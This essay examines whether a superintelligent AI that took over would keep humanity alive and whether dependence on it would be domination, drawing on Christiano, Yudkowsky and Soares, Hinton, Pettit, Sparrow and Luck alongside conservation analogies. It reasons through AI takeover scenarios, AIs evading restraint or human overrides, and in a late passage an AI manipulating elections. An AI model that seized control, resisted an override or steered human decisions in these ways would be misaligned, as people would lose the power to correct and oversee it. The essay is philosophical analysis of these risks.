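In their second reply, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that an AI might somehow acquire a humanlike wish to preserve nature. They argue that people mix that wish with all their others, so they protect pandas while unappealing creatures such as the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog die out unnoticed. Spending on American species is certainly uneven, though usefulness affects it more than charm does. The frog is a poor example. It fascinated biologists because the female raised her young in her stomach, and it vanished in the 1980s. A leading suspected cause is a fungal disease that scientists did not identify until 1998, so nobody could have treated it at the time, however much they cared.

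Their best example is parasitic insects. The larvae of jewel wasps, botflies and screwworm flies feed inside living animals, often causing great pain. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people with very advanced technology would preserve these insects exactly as they are. People might engineer larvae that numb their host, or adults that lay their eggs in plants. By the same reasoning, an AI might find some human states of mind abhorrent and produce a new breed of people without loneliness or music.

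The example supports part of this, since someone can want to keep a thing and also want to change it. But the history of the screwworm is harsher than the thought experiment. Because the larvae were killing cattle, the US government eliminated the screwworm from the country in the twentieth century by releasing huge numbers of sterile males, without waiting for a way to make the species less harmful.

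But people object to screwworms because of the harm they do to other animals. Loneliness doesn't harm others in a comparable way, so an AI would need some other reason to remove it. A closer parallel would be an AI that cared about farm animals and bred people who didn't want to eat them.

Screwworms also cannot say what they want. Christiano argued that when ordinary people try to help someone who turns out to hate the proposed help, they try something else. Soares worried less about help that people would refuse than about a series of changes in which they might accept each step but end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, like teenagers able to commit themselves permanently to their current philosophies.

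People who mainly want to preserve a species usually try to keep it wild. The kākāpō's keepers are cutting back on handling, and the black robin's managers stopped moving eggs once it was safe to do so. Breeders who wanted silk changed the silkworm far more. These cases suggest that an AI's treatment of people would depend largely on what else it wanted, as Yudkowsky and Soares say. The example of the parasites makes it plausible that an AI would alter people, but doesn't show that it is likely, because nobody knows what else an AI would want.

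Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to the argument that an AI could look after humanity with as little as a billionth of its resources. An AI that gave a tiny weight to exactly what people value would use that share well. One that gave weight to something slightly different might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer seven such cases as illustrations, and expect that a real AI would not start to do any of these things.

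People, or digital copies of them, survive in at least five of the seven cases. The cases therefore give more reason to doubt that life under such an AI would be good than to doubt that people would survive. Not wanting to die is one of the easier human preferences to identify, so an AI that cared about human wishes at all would probably get it right.

### Sparing people once, or keeping them for good

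Christiano and Soares were mostly arguing about one decision an AI would make around the time it took over. If people could feed and defend themselves, a single decision to spare them might be enough. The AI could leave them some land and sunlight and take no further interest, much as people could save wolves largely by leaving them alone. But people who depended on the AI's management would die if it lost interest in them.

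If humanity depended on an AI, people would need it to keep deciding in their favour. The AI could spare them one year and still kill them the next, but it could not easily undo killing them.

A mind with the same goals and the same information would presumably reach the same conclusion each time, so this doesn't make every year a new gamble. Suppose one AI has only a 50% chance of caring about people, but never stops if it does. Another has a 99% chance of caring at the start and a 0.1% chance of stopping in any year. By the earlier formula for lapses, people are safer with the second AI for about 680 years and with the first after that.

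#### What could make care last

Nesov thinks that even slight care could last indefinitely. People make farm animals suffer as a side effect of getting something from them, but a mature superintelligence would need nothing from people, so it would not have that reason to treat them badly. He compares the goodwill required to what people would feel towards an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which few would want to destroy if sparing it took few resources and was completely safe. Training on human writing might give AIs at least that much goodwill. He argues that it would persist if AIs were competent and coordinated enough to prevent unintended changes in their own values and their successors' values.

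An AI with no use for people would be less dangerous to them in one way, but it would also have less reason to keep them. Salmon get more money than any other listed species in America largely because people want to catch them, and the fishing industry would still want the fish even if people stopped being fond of them. But if the AI's goodwill towards people faded, it would have no other reason to look after them.

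Coordination between AIs also matters, because one that cared about people might have to deal with others that did not. If ten AIs share power and each independently has a 10% chance of caring, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. If the AIs keep their agreements, that one could offer the others something in return for leaving Earth alone. If they fight, it may lose because it is protecting people. The 65% figure is optimistic, since AIs with similar training would probably have similar values, and the chance that at least one cares might be little higher than 10%.

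#### What could end it

An AI could lose its concern for humanity without any fault in its goals. If it cared about minds in general, it would not necessarily favour those that already exist. On reflection, it might conclude that the matter and energy people use could support happier or wiser beings, and that keeping people was a waste. Christiano's critics raised this possibility. Stable goals would not prevent it, because the AI would be following its goals more thoroughly. People would need an AI that gave special weight to those already living.

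Competition could remove AIs' concern for people more slowly. Lo and Zhao's model, in which helpful behaviour erodes unless people keep rewarding it, applies here if AIs vary and compete to spread. If caring for people took only a billionth of an AI's resources, competition might take an extremely long time to eliminate it. The risk is greater if people want more, because an AI that gave them a hundredth of its resources would be at a real disadvantage to rivals that gave them nothing.

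One commenter on Nesov's essay calls the arrangement fragile because an AI that valued people slightly less would use their resources for something else, and one that valued them slightly more would share power with them. This seems exaggerated, since if a billionth of the resources is enough to keep people alive and a tenth would count as sharing power, the second share is a hundred million times the first. The more serious problem is that the sunlight or land people need could become much more valuable to an AI that was at war or in a hurry.

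Finally, an AI could fail people by mistake. The warbler's managers wanted to help it and still planted pines in a way that left it too little habitat decades later. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes than foresters, but if it looked after everyone in the same way, each mistake would affect everyone.

### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, wants AI to have a far stronger motive than slight concern. In August 2025 he told the Ai4 conference that developers should build something like maternal instincts into AI. He argued that trying to keep AI submissive will not work because systems much more intelligent than people will find ways around the rules. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

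He also addressed the worry about changing goals. According to Madata.gr's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προτείνει «μητρικά ένστικτα» για την αποφυγή αφανισμού*, he expects that most AI mothers would not want to remove the instinct, because they would not want people to die. This reasoning is sound for deliberate changes, since an AI that cares about people will judge any proposed change to itself partly by how it would affect them, and will reject one that would make it stop caring. But caring about people does not prevent accidental changes, or stop somebody else from building an AI without the instinct.

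Hinton's answer to that last danger is that caring AIs would protect people from rogue ones. He told a Toronto conference in 2026 that AIs should care about people more than about themselves, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. Under the earlier rule, that means k is above a half, whereas Christiano's argument requires perhaps a billionth. An AI that cared this much would go on protecting people in a war or at great expense, when slight concern would not be enough.

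Slight concern might arise by luck, but devotion this strong would almost certainly have to be built in deliberately. Hinton admits he does not know how to do this. In October 2026 he was still calling for AIs whose care would last even if they could modify themselves, and IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable method for building them. He has described the proposal as the best he can do so far, and has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

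The comparison with mothers also has problems. Evolution maintains maternal care because animals that neglect their young leave fewer descendants, and nothing similar would maintain it in an AI. Even strong parental instincts do not protect all offspring. Burying beetles tend their larvae but eat some of them when the carcass is too small for the whole brood. Human mothers care much more about their own children than about other people's, so a developer would have to make sure the AI did not care only about the company's customers or one country's citizens.

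A baby also has only limited control over its mother. Its crying gets her attention, but she decides what it needs. Most babies grow up and stop depending on their mothers, but in Hinton's analogy people might never stop depending on AI. One of his slides in Toronto described AIs that want people to realise their "full but rather limited potential".

### Who would be kept?

These writers do not all mean the same thing by keeping humanity:

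| Writer | What an AI might keep |
|---|---|
| Christiano | The people now alive, if the AI cares enough; with less care, perhaps only stored copies of their brains |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Most likely nobody; otherwise perhaps altered people or digital copies |
| Musk | A human civilisation that keeps developing, as a very small part of all intelligence |
| Nesov | A civilisation descended from today's, possibly with no biological humans in it |
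| Hinton | Apparently the people now alive, as a mother keeps her children |

Christiano doesn't think anyone would have to die if an AI gave humans a billionth of its concern, but he accepts that at a trillionth it might store people's brain states and run them later as simulations. Soares considers it plausible that an AI would keep such records to sell to aliens, but he counts that as death and thinks most people would agree.

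Nesov allows for an option that would take even fewer resources, in which a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and restart humanity when it was more convenient, using genetic data and internet archives. AIs posing as humans would raise the first generation. He acknowledges that this would kill everyone now living while preserving what he calls the future of humanity.

Conservation biologists try to save species, so they count the European bison as a success even though every one alive today descends from 12 animals. By that standard, an AI that kept 10,000 healthy people would have saved humanity, even if only one person in 800,000 survived. The less an AI cared, the more reason it would have to choose a small population or a set of records over eight billion people who each need food and room. The small-cost argument is therefore more persuasive about the survival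 of the species than about the survival of anyone now alive.

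## Is anything lost if the care never fails?

Suppose an AI looks after humanity without ever stopping or making a mistake, and keeps everyone alive, not just a small breeding population. The expected loss from a lapse in care is then zero, so anyone who objects to dependence only because the care might end has no objection left. But some environmental philosophers think constant management takes something away from a living thing even if it thrives, and some political philosophers think people are not free while they live at another's mercy, however kind the other is.

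### Is a managed species still wild?

The American philosopher Eric Katz has argued for decades that management destroys something valuable in nature. In *The call of the wild* (1992), he reasons that because nobody made natural things for a purpose, managing them denies their autonomy, which he calls a form of domination. He uses "domination" more loosely than political philosophers do, to mean imposing human designs on something.

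In *The Liberation of Humanity and Nature*, Katz (2002) describes nature without such designs. He imagines a copy of Fire Island, a long strip of sand off the coast of New York, with no houses, harbours or sea walls. The sea moves the sand, and the island changes without following anyone's plan. Katz considers nature there free simply because people are not shaping it.

A species under permanent management lacks this freedom. In *Nature Restoration as a Paradigm for the Human Relationship with Nature*, Hettinger reports a similar complaint by Stanley Kane, that people who restore ecosystems control nature for its own good, deciding when it will burn and which plants and animals may live there. People care for Kirtland's warbler in almost exactly this way, and the complaint would have applied just as much if the planting had gone perfectly.

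Katz applies his view even to rocks. He thinks a cliff loses a kind of autonomy when climbers hammer metal bolts into it, though he accepts that rocks are not conscious and have no good of their own. This makes his position consistent, but it weakens the case that management harms a bird, because a bolt does not make a cliff worse off. If a warbler in a planted pine loses only what the cliff loses, the loss may matter to people who value wild things without mattering to the warbler. Human autonomy is different because people have plans of their own, which a custodian could frustrate.

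*The abandonment of the ideal of wilderness* (Arias, 2024) describes rewilding, which restores ecosystems so that they can run themselves, as seeking wildness without requiring nature to be untouched. On this view, wildness means spontaneity, self-organisation and freedom from human control, so an animal can have more or less of it. California condors that find carcasses for themselves are wilder than those that eat at feeding stations, although vets treat both for lead poisoning. The kākāpō that nested at the edge of a cliff chose the site herself, and rangers dug a tunnel to make the nest safe for her chick. Kākāpō direct much of their own lives, but their managers also direct part of the species' future by using artificial insemination to influence which males' genes survive.

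In *The rewilding paradox*, Katz objects that rewilding tries to free nature from human interference by interfering with it. People who bring wolves back to a forest are still carrying out a human project. This gives the forest a human history, but the wolves don't necessarily remain under human control, just as a prisoner released by someone else is free afterwards. The objection is stronger for conservation-reliant species because people never stop intervening.

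Katz accepts some intervention but wants people to take the least intrusive course where there is a choice, such as replacing lost sand on Fire Island instead of building sea walls. Erwin (2023), writing in the *Cornell Law Review*, accepts that management makes a species less wild and favours limiting how long that management lasts. Even if care is free and never fails, either principle gives a custodian a reason to do less that it would not have if it cared only about the number of animals.

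Individual animals lose more in captivity. In *Wild Souls*, quoted in Undark's review, the environmental writer Emma Marris calls captive breeding "an exercise in total domination". She asks whether saving a species justifies restricting the autonomy of its members. The review suggests that it did for the condor. Many descendants of the last birds now live in the wild, which makes confining those birds easier to justify than if every later generation had to stay in a cage.

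### Is dependence a defect?

In *Zoopolis* (2011), a book about animals' political rights, Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka reject the idea that dependence is degrading. Animal-rights writers such as Gary Francione want people to stop breeding domesticated animals, partly because these animals depend on humans for everything. Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that everyone depends on others, and that dependence becomes degrading when others ignore or exploit it. A dog needs somebody to open the door, but it can decide when it wants to go out and let people know. Donaldson and Kymlicka call this dependent agency, the ability to act on one's own preferences with help from others who have learned to recognise them.

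In *Zoopolis*, Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka propose giving domesticated animals a form of citizenship and treating wild animals as communities with a right to govern their own territory. Outsiders could help a wild community as long as it still governed itself. The kākāpō fits neither arrangement well, since it lives in the wild but could not survive there without outside help. People who depended on an AI would be in a similar position. But either arrangement would entitle them to more than food and safety, because citizens share in decisions and self-governing communities make their own.

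Other philosophers defend human dependence. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), Alasdair MacIntyre points out that everyone begins life helpless and nobody learns to reason independently without years of care. He thinks a good community is a network in which people give care to those who need it, who are often not the people who cared for them.

Eva Kittay's *Love's Labor* (1999) draws on her experience raising her daughter Sesha, who has a severe cognitive disability and will always need care. Kittay objects to theories of justice that treat society as an agreement between independent adults, because they leave out people like Sesha and their carers. She also distinguishes unequal power from domination. Sesha's carers have far more power than she does, but they dominate her only if they use it illegitimately and against her interests. By this standard, a perfect custodian would not dominate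 those in its care.

Kittay and MacIntyre make a good case that someone can live well, and with dignity, while depending on others for life. But it doesn't follow that all of humanity could safely give up its power to one custodian. The main difficulty is that if everyone depended on the same AI, there might be nobody able to step in when it mistreated them. One-way dependence is less of a problem. Kittay's daughter Sesha can do little practical work for her carers in return, but relatives, doctors or courts can step in if a carer mistreats her.

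Ordinary mutual dependence also spreads power. Most people would starve without farmers, drivers and engineers, but none of these workers can decide on their own to starve a particular person, and they all need things from other people. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), the political philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes freedom from self-sufficiency. Free people can depend on many things, but not on another's will. A sailor, for example, can depend on the wind and still be free, because the wind has no will. If an AI chose whether to feed people, they would depend on its will.

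### Sparrow's argument

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as saying that once computers had control, people might never regain it. "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets," he said. Many researchers have responded by asking how to make a superintelligence friendly. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people should not want to be pets even if they could be sure of a kind owner.

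He relies on Pettit's theory of freedom, which goes back to the Roman contrast between a free citizen and a slave. Under this theory, one agent dominates another to the extent that three conditions hold:

1. It is able to interfere with the other.
2. It can do so on an arbitrary basis, meaning that nothing outside its own will effectively controls whether it interferes.
3. The interference would affect choices that the other is in a position to make.

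Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, or deceiving people about it. Pettit gives the example of workers who can speak freely at election time only because their employer, who could fire them for their political opinions, permits it. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes another of his images, in which freedom requires open doors and no doorkeeper who could easily close them.

A superintelligent custodian would meet the conditions about ability and choice, so the argument depends on whether its power would be arbitrary. Sparrow considers several reasons why it might not be.

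#### Benevolence and consultation

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would still be a dictator, even if it interfered only when this was good for people. A pet may roam the whole house, but only for as long as its owner allows it. He thinks power used for people's benefit is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it.

The AI might instead ask people what they wanted and then do it. Sparrow agrees that AI can be a useful tool for carrying out people's own plans. But he thinks power must be "hostage to reason". A government has to justify its actions to its citizens, and they must be able to stop it if they are not convinced, by overthrowing it as a last resort. A superintelligence could listen to people and still defeat any attempt to restrain it, so consultation would not give them control.

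#### A guarantee of friendliness

The case is harder when care is perfect, as with an AI that is certain never to want to harm people. Sparrow admits that this pushes the ideas about freedom in Pettit's republican tradition to their limits. He still thinks the AI would dominate people, because it could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if the AI's design made it impossible for it to want this. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a mind limited in this way would count as an agent.

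An AI that never will want to harm people differs very little from one that cannot want to, since the desires of both come largely from their design. It seems more useful to ask who controls the limit on what the AI wants. If people could inspect and correct its goals, the limit would work somewhat like a constitution. But if only the AI could do this, people would still be relying on its goodwill.

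If the AI had no will, people would depend on a machine without having a master. Santa Clara University's *How AI threatens human freedom* argues that they could still lose freedom. They would get excellent results from processes they did not understand, and would hand over powers they once exercised themselves. This would be a loss of skill and understanding, which people could partly avoid by continuing to learn things they no longer needed to know, as many people still sail and bake bread for pleasure.

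#### The eyeball test

Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. He thinks people could not do this with a superintelligence. They would try to please it, much as cats and dogs try to please whoever feeds them. Even if they were not afraid, they would know they survived only because it let them.

In Pettit's version, the test is whether another's power gives people good reason for fear or deference, whatever they actually feel. A powerful but unreliable custodian clearly gives them such reason. But if people knew that an AI's care was perfect and unconditional, neither flattery nor insults would change how they expected it to treat them. The part of Sparrow's argument about fear and flattery therefore depends on some risk, or at least some suspicion, that the care could fail.

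The AI still has the power, and Pettit treats this as a reason for concern in its own right, however unlikely the AI is to use it. He thinks the possibility that some agent might acquire such power later is worrying only to the extent that it is likely. The p × L calculation at the start leaves out any loss that comes from being under another's power now.

The comparison with slavery does not settle how large this loss is. Pettit quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl, who calls the wrongness of slavery and caste "heavily overdetermined", meaning that several reasons would each be enough to condemn them. Slave owners regularly used their power to beat people, force them to work and separate families. Horror at slavery is therefore weak evidence about how bad it would be to live under a power that nobody ever used.

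Niko Kolodny, whose rival theory is the main subject of Pettit's paper, thinks the central wrong is being ranked below another person. Pettit compares the two theories using Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If Torvald had only goodwill towards Nora and regretted his legal power over her, that might answer Kolodny's complaint, but Pettit would still want to change the law. Kolodny also holds that only human beings can rank above or below one another in this way, so an AI could not make people its inferiors. He accepts that other kinds of power over people may be objectionable, but thinks this is less obvious. On his theory, people would have a clearer complaint against any humans who controlled the custodian.

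### Luck's reply

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) agrees that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but doubts that this would be so bad. He compares the decision to build one to boarding a plane. People accept a small risk of a crash because the flight will probably take them where they want to go. If even the best outcome were a hijacking, they could refuse to board without calculating the odds. Sparrow's argument matters because, if it is right, even the best outcome of building a superintelligence would be bad.

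Luck restates that argument in steps:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. If they should not want this, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.
4. They should therefore not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

He then replaces the superintelligence with God, using the philosopher Richard Swinburne's idea of a being that is all-powerful, all-knowing and free of irrational influences, and that therefore always does what is best. Sparrow's reasons apply to this God too. God's goodness does not remove God's power, nobody could overthrow God however carefully God listened, and nobody could look God in the eye as an equal. So anyone who would welcome a perfectly good God must reject one of the premises.

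The comparison also bears on Sparrow's doubt about built-in limits. Most people who believe in God think God cannot want to do evil, but they still consider God an agent. Luck adds that a decent person may be incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and is still an agent. These examples are a good reason to think an AI could have some fixed limits on its desires without losing its agency.

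The argument will not persuade people who would prefer a world without God. Thomas Nagel, for example, wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there was no God. Building an AI also differs from hoping that God exists, because a company that built a superintelligent custodian would place everyone under its power, mostly without asking them. People could object to the company's decision even if the custodian turned out to be perfect.

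#### Should people want as much freedom as possible?

Luck's own solution is to give up the first premise. He thinks people should want optimal freedom, which may be less than the maximum. To show why, he imagines two futures in which new technology makes people decadent and fearful, and they decide to attack any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. In one, humanity's AI cannot act against human interests, and people destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI stops them. The second future is better, although the AI dominates people in it.

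Luck therefore prefers a custodian that gives people as much freedom as possible but can interfere when interference is right. He cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should dominate their children as little as possible but should have some dominating power over them, because removing it would damage care and intimacy. Luck claims only that domination is sometimes permissible, not that adults are like children. He is not confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have this power.

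Luck's alien example shows that people should not be free to commit atrocities, but Pettit's theory does not require that freedom. Laws restrain people without dominating them if those people share control over the laws. A court answerable to both humans and aliens could stop the attack. Luck's argument is stronger if no such court is possible, because an unaccountable rescuer is then better than a massacre. Gheaus's principle also gives only limited support for a permanent custodian. Children usually outgrow their parents' power, and anyone who defended permanent power over adults would have to show that the same care was impossible with less power.

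Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, reply to Luck's idea that an AI might rightly dominate people. They consider it highly problematic even if people understand how the AI works, and more so if they do not. People who could not follow a superintelligence's reasoning would find it hard to tell whether it was interfering for the right reasons. In Luck's argument, God is good by definition, whereas a real AI would have to be made good. Anyone who assumes perfect care assumes that somebody has succeeded in making the AI good, but people living under it might have no way to check.

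### A custodian that obeys every vote

Suppose an AI controls everything people need to live, and people vote on what it should do. It has always obeyed their votes and always will, but it could stop, and nobody could make it continue.

For Sparrow, these people would be unfree. They would be like the workers whose employer lets them speak, because their votes would take effect only with the AI's permission. Another society could hold the same votes and get the same results but have the power to overrule its AI. Nobody could tell the two apart from the record of decisions, but only the second society's votes would be binding. The first society's votes would be requests, even though the AI grants them all.

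That seems a real loss of status. Adults might reasonably resent needing their parents' permission for everything, even if the parents always gave it. But the loss is much smaller than that of slavery, and Sparrow's description of friendly superintelligence as "disastrous" for humanity seems too strong here. People who would otherwise starve would have good reason to accept the arrangement. Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets.

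Luck's defence does not fit this custodian well. He thinks an AI's power over people can be acceptable because it could stop them from doing something terrible. An AI that obeyed every vote would help people attack the aliens if they voted to. People would have lost some freedom without getting the protection that was supposed to justify the loss. Luck's argument supports a custodian that would sometimes disobey, which would make people's votes even less binding.

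An AI that obeyed votes would also leave minorities unprotected. In a world of eight billion people, a 51% majority could tell it to stop feeding the other 3.9 billion. Pettit argues that the public in a democracy does not dominate its own members, because it can act together only in the ways its constitution provides, such as elections, and so cannot readily make new plans to persecute somebody. An AI that carried out any instruction would give the majority a ready way to do so.

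Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" for political systems. If the government decides to build a prison near someone's home, that person may object, but should have good reason to think the decision was bad luck and not necessarily the result of hostility. People who lost a vote on whether to starve them could not think this. To pass the test, the custodian would have to refuse to carry out some votes, under rules that protected everyone equally and that people controlled.

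The AI could also influence how people voted. Pettit counts deception and manipulation as interference, so an AI that used either to steer an election would still be interfering, even if it then obeyed the result. A perfect custodian would not do this, but people might be unable to detect an imperfect one that did.

### What would change the verdict?

#### A power to contest

People would be freer if they could challenge the AI's decisions and win against its will. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that existing unelected institutions avoid dominating people, to the extent that they do, because those who delegate power to them can still monitor, contest and override them. Reform is the usual remedy for a dominating institution, but it does not address domination that comes from the gap in ability itself. The paper concludes that Pettit's theory probably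 needs further work before it can explain how people could contest a superintelligence's decisions.

People might not need to match the AI's intelligence if they had a physical override, such as sole control of its power supply. They would have to keep the override out of the AI's reach, which Sparrow thinks a superintelligence could prevent. They would also have to be able to survive the shutdown. If they couldn't, the override would work only as a threat, and perhaps not a believable one.

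Partial control would also help. Vinding points out in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that being "in power" covers a wide range. A democratic government is mostly in power, while even North Korea's government falls well short of absolute power. An AI that ran farms but had no control over courts, schools or the press would dominate people less than one that ran everything, provided it could not use the food supply to control the rest.

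#### A real exit

Pettit does not think a state dominates people merely because everyone has to live under some state, but he wants citizens to be able to leave the one they live in. People leaving an AI's care would need land, tools and skills as well as permission. If enough people could leave and sustain themselves, humanity would no longer be conservation-reliant, even if some individuals chose to stay.

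Being able to leave would give those who stayed less protection than employees get from being able to resign. An AI that needed nothing from people would lose nothing if they left, so the risk of their leaving would give it no reason to treat them well.

#### Several custodians

People might also be freer if they could choose among several AIs to look after them. This would work only if the AIs did not act together. In Pettit's example, hostile racists who fill a café dominate a newcomer as a group if each knows that the others would support him in harassing the newcomer. Separate agents who might someday join forces do not yet dominate anyone as a group. Several AIs could dominate people as the café customers do if each could reliably predict that the others would support it.

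Even if the AIs were independent, people would need one of them to restrain another, and unless people could make the other AIs act, people would still depend on the goodwill of at least one. In a democracy, the judges and soldiers who can refuse to serve a tyrant are also citizens who might suffer under one, but AIs would not share that vulnerability with people.

#### A custodian that gives up power

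A perfect custodian would have a reason to create some of these checks itself. If people wanted the power to overrule it, looking after them would include helping them gain that power. It could teach them to grow food without it, return land to them and give them an override that it could not disable. It might refuse because people would use their freedom to commit atrocities, as in Luck's example. Without such a reason, an AI that met every human need but kept all the power would be denying people something they wanted.
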